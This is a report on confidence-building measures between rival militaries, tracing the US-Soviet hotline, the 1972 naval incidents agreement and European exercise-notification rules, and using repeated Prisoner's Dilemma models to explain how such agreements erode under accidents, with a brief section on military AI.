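# Confidence-building measures for military AI: how hotlines, notification rules and deployment limits wear down under repeated incidents

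## What confidence-building measures are and how they are meant to work

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps rival states agree to take to avoid mistaking an accident, an exercise or a stray aircraft for the start of an attack. Governments tell each other about troop movements, keep a direct line open for emergencies, or promise to hold certain forces back from a border. The United States and the Soviet Union began the modern practice after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. The term entered diplomacy in 1975 with the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which 35 states signed in Helsinki. States in South Asia, the Middle East and Latin America later developed their own measures, and diplomats have since applied the idea to outer space, computer networks and the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces.

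CBMs provide information and predictability without reducing arsenals, which distinguishes them from arms control. The Helsinki rules did not require any state to give up weapons, whereas the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles committed Washington and Moscow to eliminating a whole class of them. *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher, 1998) uses an older phrase to describe what CBMs provide, "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats".

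Under the guidelines that the United Nations (1988) endorsed, CBMs are neither a substitute nor a precondition for disarmament, and must not divert attention from it. This separation is probably meant to stop governments from offering CBMs in place of disarmament, which demands more of them. The distinction is not always sharp. A rule that keeps tanks fifty kilometres from a frontier limits what an army can do at short notice without reducing the number of tanks, and the guidelines allow for CBMs that limit military options in this way.

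### Three kinds of measure

Nair and Basu (2021), in *Confidence-Building Measures and Norm Diffusion in South Asia*, follow earlier scholars in sorting CBMs by objective: communication, transparency or constraint.

Communication measures give two sides a way to talk when something has gone wrong. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

Transparency measures give the other side information before it has to ask. The CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975; online version 2016) committed its signatories to announce any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, with its purpose, area, dates and the forces involved. Such a duty is a notification rule, and 25,000 troops was its notification threshold, below which notice was optional.

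Constraint measures restrict conduct. In 1996 India and China agreed that neither would open fire or hunt with guns within two kilometres of the line that separates their forces in the Himalayas. A constraint on the location, number or use of forces or weapons in an area is a deployment limit. Many agreements combine different kinds of measures. The US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, for example, included both rules of behaviour for warships and regular consultation between the two navies.

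### The causal claim

The argument that confidence-building measures can prevent a war is easiest to follow through an example. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) mentions the case of a drone that strays by accident into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment.

1. An ambiguous event occurs. On a radar screen, a navigation failure looks much like a spying flight or the opening of a raid.
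2. Each side infers what the other intends. The defenders have minutes and little information, so they fill the gap with what they already believe about the neighbour. The drone's owners may not yet know that they have lost it, and see only that air defences across the border have gone on alert.
3. Fear or pride pushes towards a hard response. A commander who expects a strike may lose his forces by waiting. A government that expects no strike may still not want the public to watch it tolerate an intrusion.
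4. One side acts, and its act becomes the next ambiguous event for the other.

A CBM is meant to work by breaking one of these links. A strip where neither side flies drones makes the first step rarer. Advance notice of a test flight supplies an innocent explanation before anyone starts guessing, and a hotline can supply one afterwards. A ban on firearms along a patrol route acts late in the chain and is meant to keep a scuffle from turning into a shooting.

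Official texts emphasise the second step. The CSCE states warned of the danger of misunderstanding or miscalculation where governments lack clear and timely information about military activities. The fear of a first strike is also well documented. The OSCE, which succeeded the CSCE, traces the notice rule to worries that an army could use a big exercise as cover for a surprise attack.

Loss of face gets much less attention. The UN guidelines do not mention it, but Krepon, in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, gives an example from the 1990s, when the Indian and Pakistani governments avoided any step that might look conciliatory while provocations continued. This is a gap in the theory, because a phone call can correct a false belief but does much less when both governments know what happened and neither can hold back from responding without losing face.

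The other difficulty is deception, since an army planning an attack can send a notice describing its assembly as an exercise. The stronger agreements therefore add observers or inspections. Even an unverified notification rule has some use as an alarm, because an attacker who wants surprise has a motive to break it by staying silent. Krepon recommends that states treat a breach of agreed guidelines as grounds for a higher state of alert.

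### The rival claim

Some who know the record well think that better relations mostly produce CBMs, rather than the reverse. Lachowski and Rotfeld (2002), in *Success or Failure?*, reviewed European measures up to the turn of the century and concluded that CBMs are part of the result of a wider improvement in relations, not its cause. They call confidence a "fair-weather" feature that can hardly exist in a crisis. Nair and Basu cite officials who similarly judged that the nuclear talks between India and Pakistan reflected the state of relations and did little to change it. On this account, governments sign CBMs when relations are improving, and a government that has come to want a confrontation will not use a hotline.

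Fisher suggests that CBMs in Cold War Europe may have shifted perceptions, strengthened a change already under way, or hardly mattered, and she leaves the question open. Their effect is hard to isolate because states tend to agree on CBMs when conditions have become favourable. In Europe those conditions included two stable blocs, borders that both had come to accept, and a shared dread of nuclear war, and any calm that followed might have come from them rather than from the measures. Nair and Basu face the same problem in South Asia, where nobody can reliably establish what would have happened without the agreements. They still conclude that CBMs there failed to stop small violations but helped to keep them from growing into full-scale conflict. That conclusion needs some caution because India, Pakistan and China all have nuclear weapons, which may also have discouraged escalation.

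The two claims are not strict opposites, because the first is about whether a message gets through in a single crisis and the second is about how a relationship drifts over years. They differ on what happens when relations are poor. A measure that kept working between declared enemies would be evidence against the second claim, while one that lapsed as tension rose, although neither government wanted a war, would support it.

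Krepon gives a possible example of the first sort. Israel and Syria had no diplomatic relations, but from 1974 they kept to zones of reduced forces along the Golan Heights for more than two decades, while American aircraft monitored both sides. He prefers to call such arrangements conflict avoidance measures, since they require no trust, only that leaders want to avoid an accidental war. The example is slightly weaker than it looks, because an outside power did the monitoring, and few rivals have one that both will accept.

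### Promises in politics and in law

A CBM can be a treaty, which is binding under international law, or a politically binding commitment, which governments make publicly to one another without creating law. The Helsinki notice rule was weaker than either, because the signatories recorded that it was voluntary. Lachowski and Rotfeld judge that it had almost no effect on the Soviet manoeuvres that put pressure on Poland in 1981. Governments could not insist that others comply until 1986, when the CSCE states made a new set of measures politically binding at Stockholm.

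Puscas observes that the voluntary nature of CBMs has made them harder to implement and check, but has at times given states a reason to take part. According to the UN guidelines, a political commitment may also become customary international law if states follow it consistently for a long time and come to regard it as a legal duty.

Nair and Basu point out that most CBMs include no penalty for a state that breaks its political commitments. The only enforcement is the other side's reaction, which depends on how that side interprets the breach.

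### Routine friction

Every agreement of this kind faces routine friction, meaning repeated incidents below the level of armed conflict, such as close intercepts between aircraft, stray drones, scuffles between patrols and late notices. Puscas notes that military encounters below the threshold of war rarely escalate, since commanders usually look for a way out. This makes the effect of CBMs hard to measure, because most incidents would have ended quietly anyway.

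Friction has three sources. One is accident, which can reasonably include incompetence and lack of money. Lachowski and Rotfeld attributed most minor breaches of the European rules to technical or financial causes or to inexperience, and found that other states generally tolerated them.

Another is probing, a deliberate small violation that tests the other side or shifts the status quo. The offender often passes it off as an accident. Krepon describes India and Pakistan in the 1990s as jabbing at each other's weak points while avoiding open war.

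The remaining source is disagreement, whether sincere or self-serving, about what the rule permits. When Russia moved large forces into position for the war in Chechnya in December 1994, it did not notify its CSCE partners. It argued that the rules did not apply to a domestic crisis and that press coverage provided enough transparency. The other governments rejected both arguments. Five years later, Russian inspectors complained that during the Kosovo war NATO forces in Albania and Macedonia had kept them out of areas they were entitled to see. NATO pointed to an exception for sensitive sites, but Germany, itself a NATO member, found the American case for secrecy in Macedonia rather unconvincing.

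Outsiders find it hard to tell why a state has not complied with a measure. In March 2000 the United States asked to inspect an area of Uzbekistan under the European rules. The Uzbek authorities refused the date, citing first organisational problems and then a lack of resources, and also suggested that the rules did not cover the area. The refusal might have been the result of an overstretched ministry, a sincere legal view or a test of how much the United States would put up with. Under the UN guidelines, states should define the details of a measure precisely, which leaves less room for disagreement about the rules but does nothing about a lack of resources or deliberate testing.

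A hypothetical example shows why the confusion matters. Suppose a peaceful army sends its notices on time in 95 cases out of 100, and an army preparing an attack does so in only 20. A missing notice is then sixteen times as likely before an attack (80 in 100) as in ordinary times (5 in 100), which makes it urgent enough to report to a minister immediately. If careless staff work lowers the peaceful army's record to 60 in 100, a missing notice is only twice as likely before an attack. The rule has then lost most of its value as a warning, even though it is still in force and nobody has acted in bad faith.

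### Five stages of erosion

Erosion is the decline of an agreement under pressures like these. The UN guidelines contain no scale for it, so the one below is this report's own tool for comparing cases, not a finding from the literature.

| Stage | What a state does |
|---|---|
| Non-use | Leaves the hotline silent in an incident, or never sets up what it agreed to |
| Partial compliance | Carries out some duties and neglects others, or carries them out late |
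| Evasion | Arranges its activity, or its reading of the text, so that the duty never applies |
| Suspension | Announces that it will stop applying the agreement for the time being |
| Withdrawal | Leaves the agreement altogether |

A silent hotline is weak evidence of the first stage, since it may only mean that nothing has happened. A clearer example is the very ambitious set of measures that North and South Korea negotiated in the early 1990s, most of which, by Krepon's account, they hardly carried out. Several former Soviet republics complied only partially in that decade. They generally accepted inspections but fell short in providing information about their military activities, plans and budgets. On evasion, a Russian delegate remarked in 2000 that a state could mount a mass-scale operation with ships or aircraft alone and stay outside the European rules, which dealt with land forces.

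States need not pass through the stages in order, and two clauses of one agreement can be at different stages. The boundaries between stages also depend on whose interpretation one accepts. Russia's silence in 1994 was evasion if its legal argument was a pretext, but a simple breach if the argument was sincere and wrong. States can also move back through the stages. During the second Chechen war, Russia confirmed in October 1999 that its forces had exceeded some of the thresholds, and in June 2000 it let a multinational team of observers visit its units.

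### What military AI covers

Military AI is any AI that armed forces use. Puscas lists logistics, readiness checks, mission planning, battlefield data processing, target identification and navigation as uses. For CBMs, the main division is between decision aids and autonomous systems. A decision aid sorts information, makes predictions or proposes actions, and leaves the action to a person. An autonomous system is a vehicle or weapon that chooses some of its own actions once launched. The division is not always clear, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a target proposed by software has little real say in the decision.

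The two tend to enter the chain of escalation at different points. Software that mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles, one of Puscas's examples, leads a headquarters to misjudge what the other side is doing, and no foreign observer can see the mistake. A drone with faulty navigation causes the ambiguous event itself, in full view. An air-defence system that fires on its own at something that is not a threat goes straight from the event to the response, so a hotline call could begin only after the shot. Puscas worries that such a system may be less flexible than an experienced commander, who is usually the one to find a way out of an incident.

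## Hotlines, naval rules and exercise notices in the Cold War, 1963–1992

### A written line between two capitals

Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated an end to the Cuban missile crisis through letters that were slow to arrive. The message of 26 October 1962 in which Khrushchev first outlined a settlement took roughly half a day to get from Moscow to Washington, because embassy staff had to translate it, encode it and send it in sections. Before American officials had answered, a second message arrived with harder terms, and they could not tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or his colleagues had overruled him. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled giving his own urgent telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came for them on a bicycle. By the end, Khrushchev was having his messages read out on Radio Moscow to save time, which also made his terms public.

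In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in Geneva to set up a direct link, which opened at the end of August. It used teleprinters in Washington and Moscow, not telephones, connected by a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language and translated what it received. Operators enciphered the traffic with tapes of random characters that they used only once. This method was secure and already well known, so using it revealed nothing about either side's own codes.

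The two governments deliberately chose text over voice for the hotline. A leader on the telephone has to answer at once, through an interpreter, and may read too much into a pause or a tone. A written message gives leaders time to consult, gives translators exact words to work on, and leaves both governments with the same record. Written exchanges are slower, however, because drafting, translating and approving a reply takes far longer than sending it.

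Operators sent test messages every hour of every day, usually passages of literature with no political meaning. Regular testing is a simple way to tell a failed hotline from one that nobody needs to use. A bulldozer driver near Copenhagen once cut the cable, and so did a Finnish farmer with a plough. Because the tests were so frequent, operators could discover such breaks before a crisis.

The hotline was first used in a crisis in June 1967, when the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged about twenty messages during the six-day war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Sinai coast, and the US fleet sent carrier aircraft towards the scene. Soviet observers could have taken this for American entry into the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only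 to investigate, and asked him to inform the others concerned. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline headed off a possible misreading on 8 June, but there was no misreading for it to correct on 10 June.

The hotline also could not prevent false answers. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter protested over the hotline. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, which Carter regarded as a lie.

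Two later agreements upgraded the hotline. The first, in 1971, added satellite circuits, which entered service in 1978 and ended the reliance on a cable that farm work could cut. The second, in 1984, added fax so that each side could send maps. A separate agreement in 1973 required the two governments to begin urgent consultations immediately if their relations involved a risk of nuclear conflict. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists that duty as still in force.

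Routine incidents did little harm to the hotline, probably because leaders never used it for routine matters. The captains and pilots who faced these incidents needed a different measure.

### Harassment at sea

Until about 1960, dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened mostly in the air. American aircraft gathered intelligence along the Soviet border and, for a time, inside it. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites one account that the United States lost more than 200 airmen in such incidents. In the 1960s the encounters shifted to the sea as the Soviet navy grew and began to operate far from home.

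In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, describes low passes by aircraft, mock attacks and "shouldering", in which one ship deliberately bumps another. Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan while the destroyer was trying to keep them from disrupting flights from the carrier *Hornet*. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes by the carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. Pedrozo's examples are all of Soviet conduct, but the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, describes threatening movements by both sides.

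The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in March 1968. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, and the navies then needed only two rounds of talks, in October 1971 and May 1972, to reach agreement. The US Secretary of the Navy, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during Nixon's summit with Brezhnev. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, it was one of nearly a dozen agreements signed there, and the major nuclear arms treaties overshadowed it.

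### What the 1972 agreement requires

Captains must follow the international rules for preventing collisions, and must keep well clear of the other side's ships. Beyond that:

- Ships must not hinder the manoeuvres of the other side's formations, and must stay out of the way of ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling.
- Ships that are shadowing the other side may keep watching, but from a distance that avoids collision and without "embarrassing or endangering" the ship they follow.
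- Crews must use agreed signals when ships manoeuvre in sight of one another, and must signal when submarines are exercising below.
- Nobody may simulate an attack on the other side's ships or aircraft, launch objects towards its ships, or shine lights on their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with caution, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Each side gives notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of anything it plans that could endanger ships or aircraft.

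None of these clauses gives a distance in metres. Two captains can disagree in good faith about what counts as "well clear", so the text is less precise than the UN guidelines recommend. The accompanying procedure makes up for much of this by letting the officers who apply the rules settle their meaning over time. A navy that thinks the other has broken a rule reports it through the naval attaché, the officer who represents the navy at the embassy. Once a year, delegations from the two navies meet, alternately in Moscow and Washington, to review the year's cases.

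Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel was the chief American delegate at the first review, in May 1973. According to the historian Winkler in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), Weinel told his team to avoid boasting, to take no interest in secrets and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. The meeting produced a protocol in which both navies promised not to simulate attacks on the other side's merchant ships.

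### What the incident counts show

Pedrozo writes that the number of incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. He takes the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon and does not define an incident. Winkler also describes a substantial drop over the first decade, and John Lehman, Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

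The figures are weaker evidence that the 1972 agreement caused the decline. Redden and Saunders report that dangerous encounters had already dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, partly because Washington had made its concern known. They rose again in 1970 with *Okean 70*, an exercise of more than 200 Soviet ships. Since encounters fell and rose this much without an agreement, they could also have fallen after 1972 without one, particularly as overall relations between Washington and Moscow were improving.

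The counts also do not show how often the navies met. Suppose that ships and aircraft came close 1,000 times a year before the agreement, and 100 of those meetings led to incidents. If better relations then cut the meetings to 400, 40 incidents would be the same rate of one in ten, and the rules would not have changed behaviour. If the meetings instead rose to 2,000 because the Soviet navy was still expanding, 40 incidents would be one in fifty, a fivefold improvement. The growth of the Soviet fleet makes the second case more likely, but incident counts alone cannot confirm it.

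Changes in particular practices are better evidence because they followed complaints. At a news conference in 1983, which Winkler describes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped." The Soviets had complained in turn about how American fighters closed in on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Lehman's testimony is more credible because he was not inclined to favor agreements with Moscow.

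### Bad years: 1973, 1980, 1983 and 1988

The agreement met a serious test in October 1973, its second year, when the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in the Arab-Israeli war and nearly 150 of their warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo says no serious incident occurred between the two navies and partly credits the agreement.

In April 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the Americans sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. They counted six Soviet violations of the agreement in eight days, protested to the Soviet naval attaché, and then recorded two more incidents before the end of the month. The annual review of the agreement was due in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already thought of moving it to Vienna because of Afghanistan, and the head of the US Navy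 now considered postponing it. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponement because the Soviets could claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. He added that the review was the place to seek redress for violations.

His argument prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow. The Americans showed their displeasure by declining lavish hospitality outside the capital. This annoyed their hosts, who kept saying that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews stayed austere under Reagan. Earlier Soviet visitors had toured New York, but the officers who came in 1981 saw a hardware store in the Virginia suburbs. The work continued, and Winkler calls the talks of 1981 to 1983 cordial.

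On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. American and Japanese ships searched for the wreck in the Sea of Japan, and the Soviet navy tried to obstruct them. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, an American officer involved in reviews of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, commander of the Pacific Fleet, described the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets then stopped. At the 1984 review Kurth found the Soviets open about their conduct and eager to restore confidence. All this testimony is American and may overstate how well the procedure worked, but the harassment it describes did not lead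 to a collision.

The agreement did not apply to the shooting itself, because it covers ships and military aircraft over the high seas, not civilian aircraft in Soviet airspace.

The Black Sea incident of February 1988 also fell outside the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union regarded as its territorial sea, and Soviet warships deliberately bumped both. The US Navy was exercising what it saw as the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a state's coastal waters if they do nothing hostile there. Moscow accepted the right in principle but allowed warships to use it only in certain lanes, and it had opened none in the Black Sea. The Soviet captains were enforcing one reading of the law on ships that had come to assert another. Neither crew had misunderstood the other,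 and rules of good seamanship do not settle such a dispute.

The governments settled the dispute separately in September 1989, when Secretary of State James Baker and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze issued a common interpretation of innocent passage. Lacy (1991) explains in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* that it took the relevant rules from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. McKinney, an international relations scholar who recommends a similar bargain for the South China Sea, stresses that one side explicitly acknowledged something while the other made an implicit commitment. Once Moscow had conceded the legal point, Washington could stop pressing it in the Black Sea.

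### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

A second accord covered some of what the naval rules left out. The American and Soviet military chiefs, Admiral William Crowe and General Mikhail Moiseyev, signed it in Moscow on 12 June 1989. *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, notes that military officers had never before led such negotiations. The accord, which the United Nations published as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), applies to armies and air forces as well as navies.

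It covers four activities. One is accidental or forced entry into the other side's territory. The crew must keep trying to make radio contact, and the other side must give instructions and what help it can. The crew then leaves or goes to a place the other side names, where it may contact its embassy and get help with repairs.

The next activity the accord covers is the use of lasers that could injure people or damage equipment. Soldiers who intend to use one near the other side must try to give warning, and must stop if it is doing harm. The 1972 agreement had no such clause, but later naval agreements between other states did, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). The accord also covers harmful interference with command networks, and dangerous obstruction in any "special caution area" that both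 sides agree to designate. The Los Angeles Times article *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* gave the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war as an example of the kind of region meant.

The annexes list radio frequencies, phrases and visual signals that a tank commander or pilot can use to communicate directly with his counterpart on the other side. In 1972 the navies sent complaints through attachés in the capitals, which is adequate for a grievance but far too slow for a lost pilot. A joint military commission meets every year to examine compliance, much like the naval review.

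The accord has clear limits. It preserves each side's right of self-defence, and either party may leave on six months' notice. It covers only unintentional entry, so a defender still has to decide whether an intruder is lost or pretending to be. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had not designed it to prevent cases like that of the Korean airliner. It came into force on 1 January 1990, when the Cold War was nearly over, so it was never tested during the rivalry it was meant to regulate.

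### Exercise notices, 1975 to 1992

The two alliances' land forces rarely came as close to each other as their navies did, and the rules for land forces mainly covered exercises. These rules developed in four steps.

| | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 | Vienna 1990 | Vienna 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification threshold | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Unchanged | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
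| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary invitation | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Unchanged | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspection on demand | None | Up to three a year in each state, without right of refusal | Unchanged, with added visits to check data on units | Unchanged |
| Standing | Voluntary | Politically binding | Politically binding | Politically binding |

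The Helsinki rule had weaknesses besides being voluntary. Inside the Soviet Union it covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along the western border, so manoeuvres in most of the country did not have to be announced, and it gave nobody the right to check a notice. In September 1981, six years after signature and with Poland in political crisis, the Soviet army held a very large exercise called *Zapad-81* near the Polish border. Moscow gave notice but left out basic details such as the number of troops, and Washington accused it of breaking the Helsinki commitment. This was partial compliance on the scale of erosion introduced above.

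NATO governments drew up their aims for a stricter regime in October 1983, which Hughes (2024) lists in *Is Security Still the Chiefest Enemy?* They wanted to accustom Eastern states to openness, discourage the use of force for political pressure, and set rules that Eastern armies could not obey while preparing an effective attack. A breach of the notification rules would then warn of a possible attack.

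The following month NATO ran *Able Archer 83*, an exercise in which headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Hughes calls Soviet fears that it might be cover for a real attack the most dangerous incident of this type, but notes that historians dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were. The exercise tested staffs and communications and did not depend on moving divisions, so a threshold based on troop numbers was a poor way to catch it.

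The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 addressed many of the defects seen in 1981. It extended the zone to the Urals, halved the notification threshold and doubled the notice period. A state that doubted a notice could demand an inspection, and its inspectors had to be admitted within 36 hours. Krepon regards the Soviet acceptance of compulsory inspection as one of the most important breakthroughs in US-Soviet relations. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987. Each state also had to publish a calendar of the next year's exercises. Any exercise of more than 40,000 troops that was missing from the calendar was forbidden, so a sudden massing of forces on that scale became a breach whatever its purpose.

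The Vienna Document of 1990 addressed another problem with exercise notices, which were hard to interpret without knowing what forces an army normally had and where. Hughes mentions a complaint from 1989 that Soviet units used special names during exercises, which made it harder for observers to work out who was taking part. Under the document, states exchanged detailed figures each year on their forces, deployments, major weapons programmes and budgets, and could visit each other's units to check the figures. Any state that saw unusual military activity could demand an explanation, which was due within 48 hours.

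By 1992 the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved and armies were shrinking, so rules written for the exercises of the 1980s would have covered very few new ones. The second Vienna Document therefore lowered the thresholds again. It also set a kind of deployment limit, allowing each state no more than one exercise of over 40,000 troops in two years, and required states to demonstrate new types of major equipment to other states.

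Hughes finds little evidence that these measures gave either alliance confidence in the other's good intentions. He blames competitive bargaining, which left gaps in what states had to reveal, and a confusion of confidence with security, which focused attention on an adversary's capabilities rather than its intentions. He also argues that the rules were too rigid to keep up with changes in technology.

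This is a fair criticism of the name "confidence-building", but NATO's own list of aims suggests it wanted protection at least as much as trust. The record cannot show whether the stronger rules would have held when relations were bad. Helsinki was in force during the tension of the early 1980s and performed poorly, whereas Stockholm and Vienna came as relations were improving, which fits the rival claim that CBMs follow improvements in political relations. The stronger rules were not seriously tested until decades later, and *Reducing Military Risk in Europe* (Anthony, 2019) found the European measures in significant decay.

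Exercise notification rules largely excluded navies. In March 1989 Moscow proposed notices, observers and size limits for naval exercises, much like those the West had championed on land. Washington refused. According to Lacy, it reasoned that the United States reached its allies by sea and the Soviet Union reached its own by land, so equal limits on ships would hurt the Americans far more. A Soviet general replied that removing one set of imbalances while keeping the other violated basic fairness. Both arguments have some force. The two navies' cooperation was limited to how their ships behaved near each other, because the US Navy would not negotiate over where its ships went or how many sailed.

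### Why the naval agreement lasted

The naval agreement and the Helsinki notice rule went through the same bad years, but only the naval agreement's procedures were still working afterward. In an early explanation, *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the American political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones stressed that professional officers ran the agreement quietly, away from the political quarrels of the day. Peter Schoette, a diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled in an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute that the reviews stayed out of the media, and that a Soviet admiral admitted a violation by one of his pilots and promised to punish the pilot. The admiral would probably not have said this in public.

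Redden and Saunders think both sides agreed in 1972 chiefly because each feared that an incident among crowded fleets could escalate beyond control. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the talks that naval leaders in Moscow doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity or ship-handling skill for such encounters. By then, both countries also had intelligence ships working off the other's coasts, so each had something to lose from harassment. Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian writing in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, is more sceptical. He concludes from American records that each government wanted to reduce incidents in the way that best suited its other aims, and that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation.

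The two explanations differ over what officers would do when their government's interests conflicted with the rules. The crises of 1973 and 1980 do little to settle this, because a war in the Middle East or Afghanistan gave neither navy a reason to want collisions, so both explanations predict that the agreement would hold. In the Black Sea in 1988 interests did conflict with the rules, and the bumping happened despite fifteen years of cordial reviews. That favours Redden and Saunders, although the professional channel had no authority over territorial waters, and its defenders could fairly say that nobody had asked it to work there.

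The insulation also depended on political leaders, who granted it and could withdraw it. Pentagon civilians considered moving the 1980 review, and Reagan's defence secretary decided whether his delegates could spend a night outside Moscow. A lawyer saved the 1980 meeting by arguing that cancelling it would hurt US interests.

The 1984 review is harder to explain by an interest in safety alone. Soviet officers stopped the harassment and also worked to repair the relationship. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it set the navy apart as the one Soviet service that dealt directly with its American counterpart. Redden and Saunders mention the same motive and add that this distinction may have helped the navy compete for money at home. If this is right, Soviet admirals had a reason beyond safety to keep the reviews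 going, and so to restrain captains whose behaviour might end them. The Helsinki notices had no comparable protection, because they required the Soviet army to reveal its plans and gave it little in return.

Reciprocity was also quicker at sea. A captain who shouldered an American destroyer could expect the same treatment within days, while a government that sent an incomplete exercise notice received a diplomatic complaint. This is one reason to be cautious about later proposals to copy the naval agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft, whose owners have no crew at risk.

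The agreement outlived the conditions that Redden and Saunders identify. Détente was over by 1980, and after 1991 the Russian fleet no longer matched the American one globally. Yet in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea, the two navies still held their annual review in Moscow and discussed Russian intercepts of American aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). Fear of escalation had presumably persisted, but the meeting also took little effort, and by then officers on both sides had inherited it as a routine part of their job.

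## Why agreements decay when accidents repeat: the models of the 1980s and 1990s

The American and Soviet navies kept their 1972 agreement working although incidents never stopped. Many reciprocal arrangements fail when incidents keep happening, even if neither side wants to break them. In the 1980s and 1990s game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, worked out why. Their models are far simpler than real encounters at a border or at sea, but they can be used to estimate roughly how much damage accidents do and how forgiving a state can safely be.

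### The repeated game

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For two states with a CBM, cooperating means keeping to the agreement and defecting means breaching it. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) uses the traditional payoffs, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

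A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition can change this, because a player who defects in one round may be punished in a later one. Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs played the game against each other many times. A very simple program called tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, so it punishes every breach at once and resumes cooperation as soon as the other side does. Similarly, a captain who shoved another ship could expect to be shoved back.

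### One accident between two reciprocators

Axelrod's programs carried out their moves without error and had accurate information about each other's moves. If one pilot strays too close by mistake, the other side copies what looks like a breach. By then the first side has returned to good behaviour, but it sees a breach and copies that. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the two players as alternating out of phase, with little hope of escaping the deadlock.

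Only another accident can end the alternation. Suppose that errors are rare and as likely to turn a breach into compliance as the reverse. The pair can then be in one of three conditions:

- Both comply. An error starts the alternation.
- They alternate. An error by the side about to comply leaves both breaching, and an error by the side about to breach leaves both complying. The two are equally likely.
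- Both breach. An error starts the alternation again.

In the long run, both sides comply a quarter of the time, both breach a quarter of the time, and for the remaining half they take turns breaching. Each side therefore complies half the time overall. The average payoff is 2.25 points instead of 3, the same as if both sides chose by coin toss.

Molander (1985) published this result in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* and found that the deterioration occurs however rare the errors, which game theorists call noise. Rarer accidents only delay it. If each side errs on one move in a hundred, the first error comes after about 50 moves on average. That is less than two months for two fleets that meet every day, and about 25 years for two governments that exchange notices twice a year.

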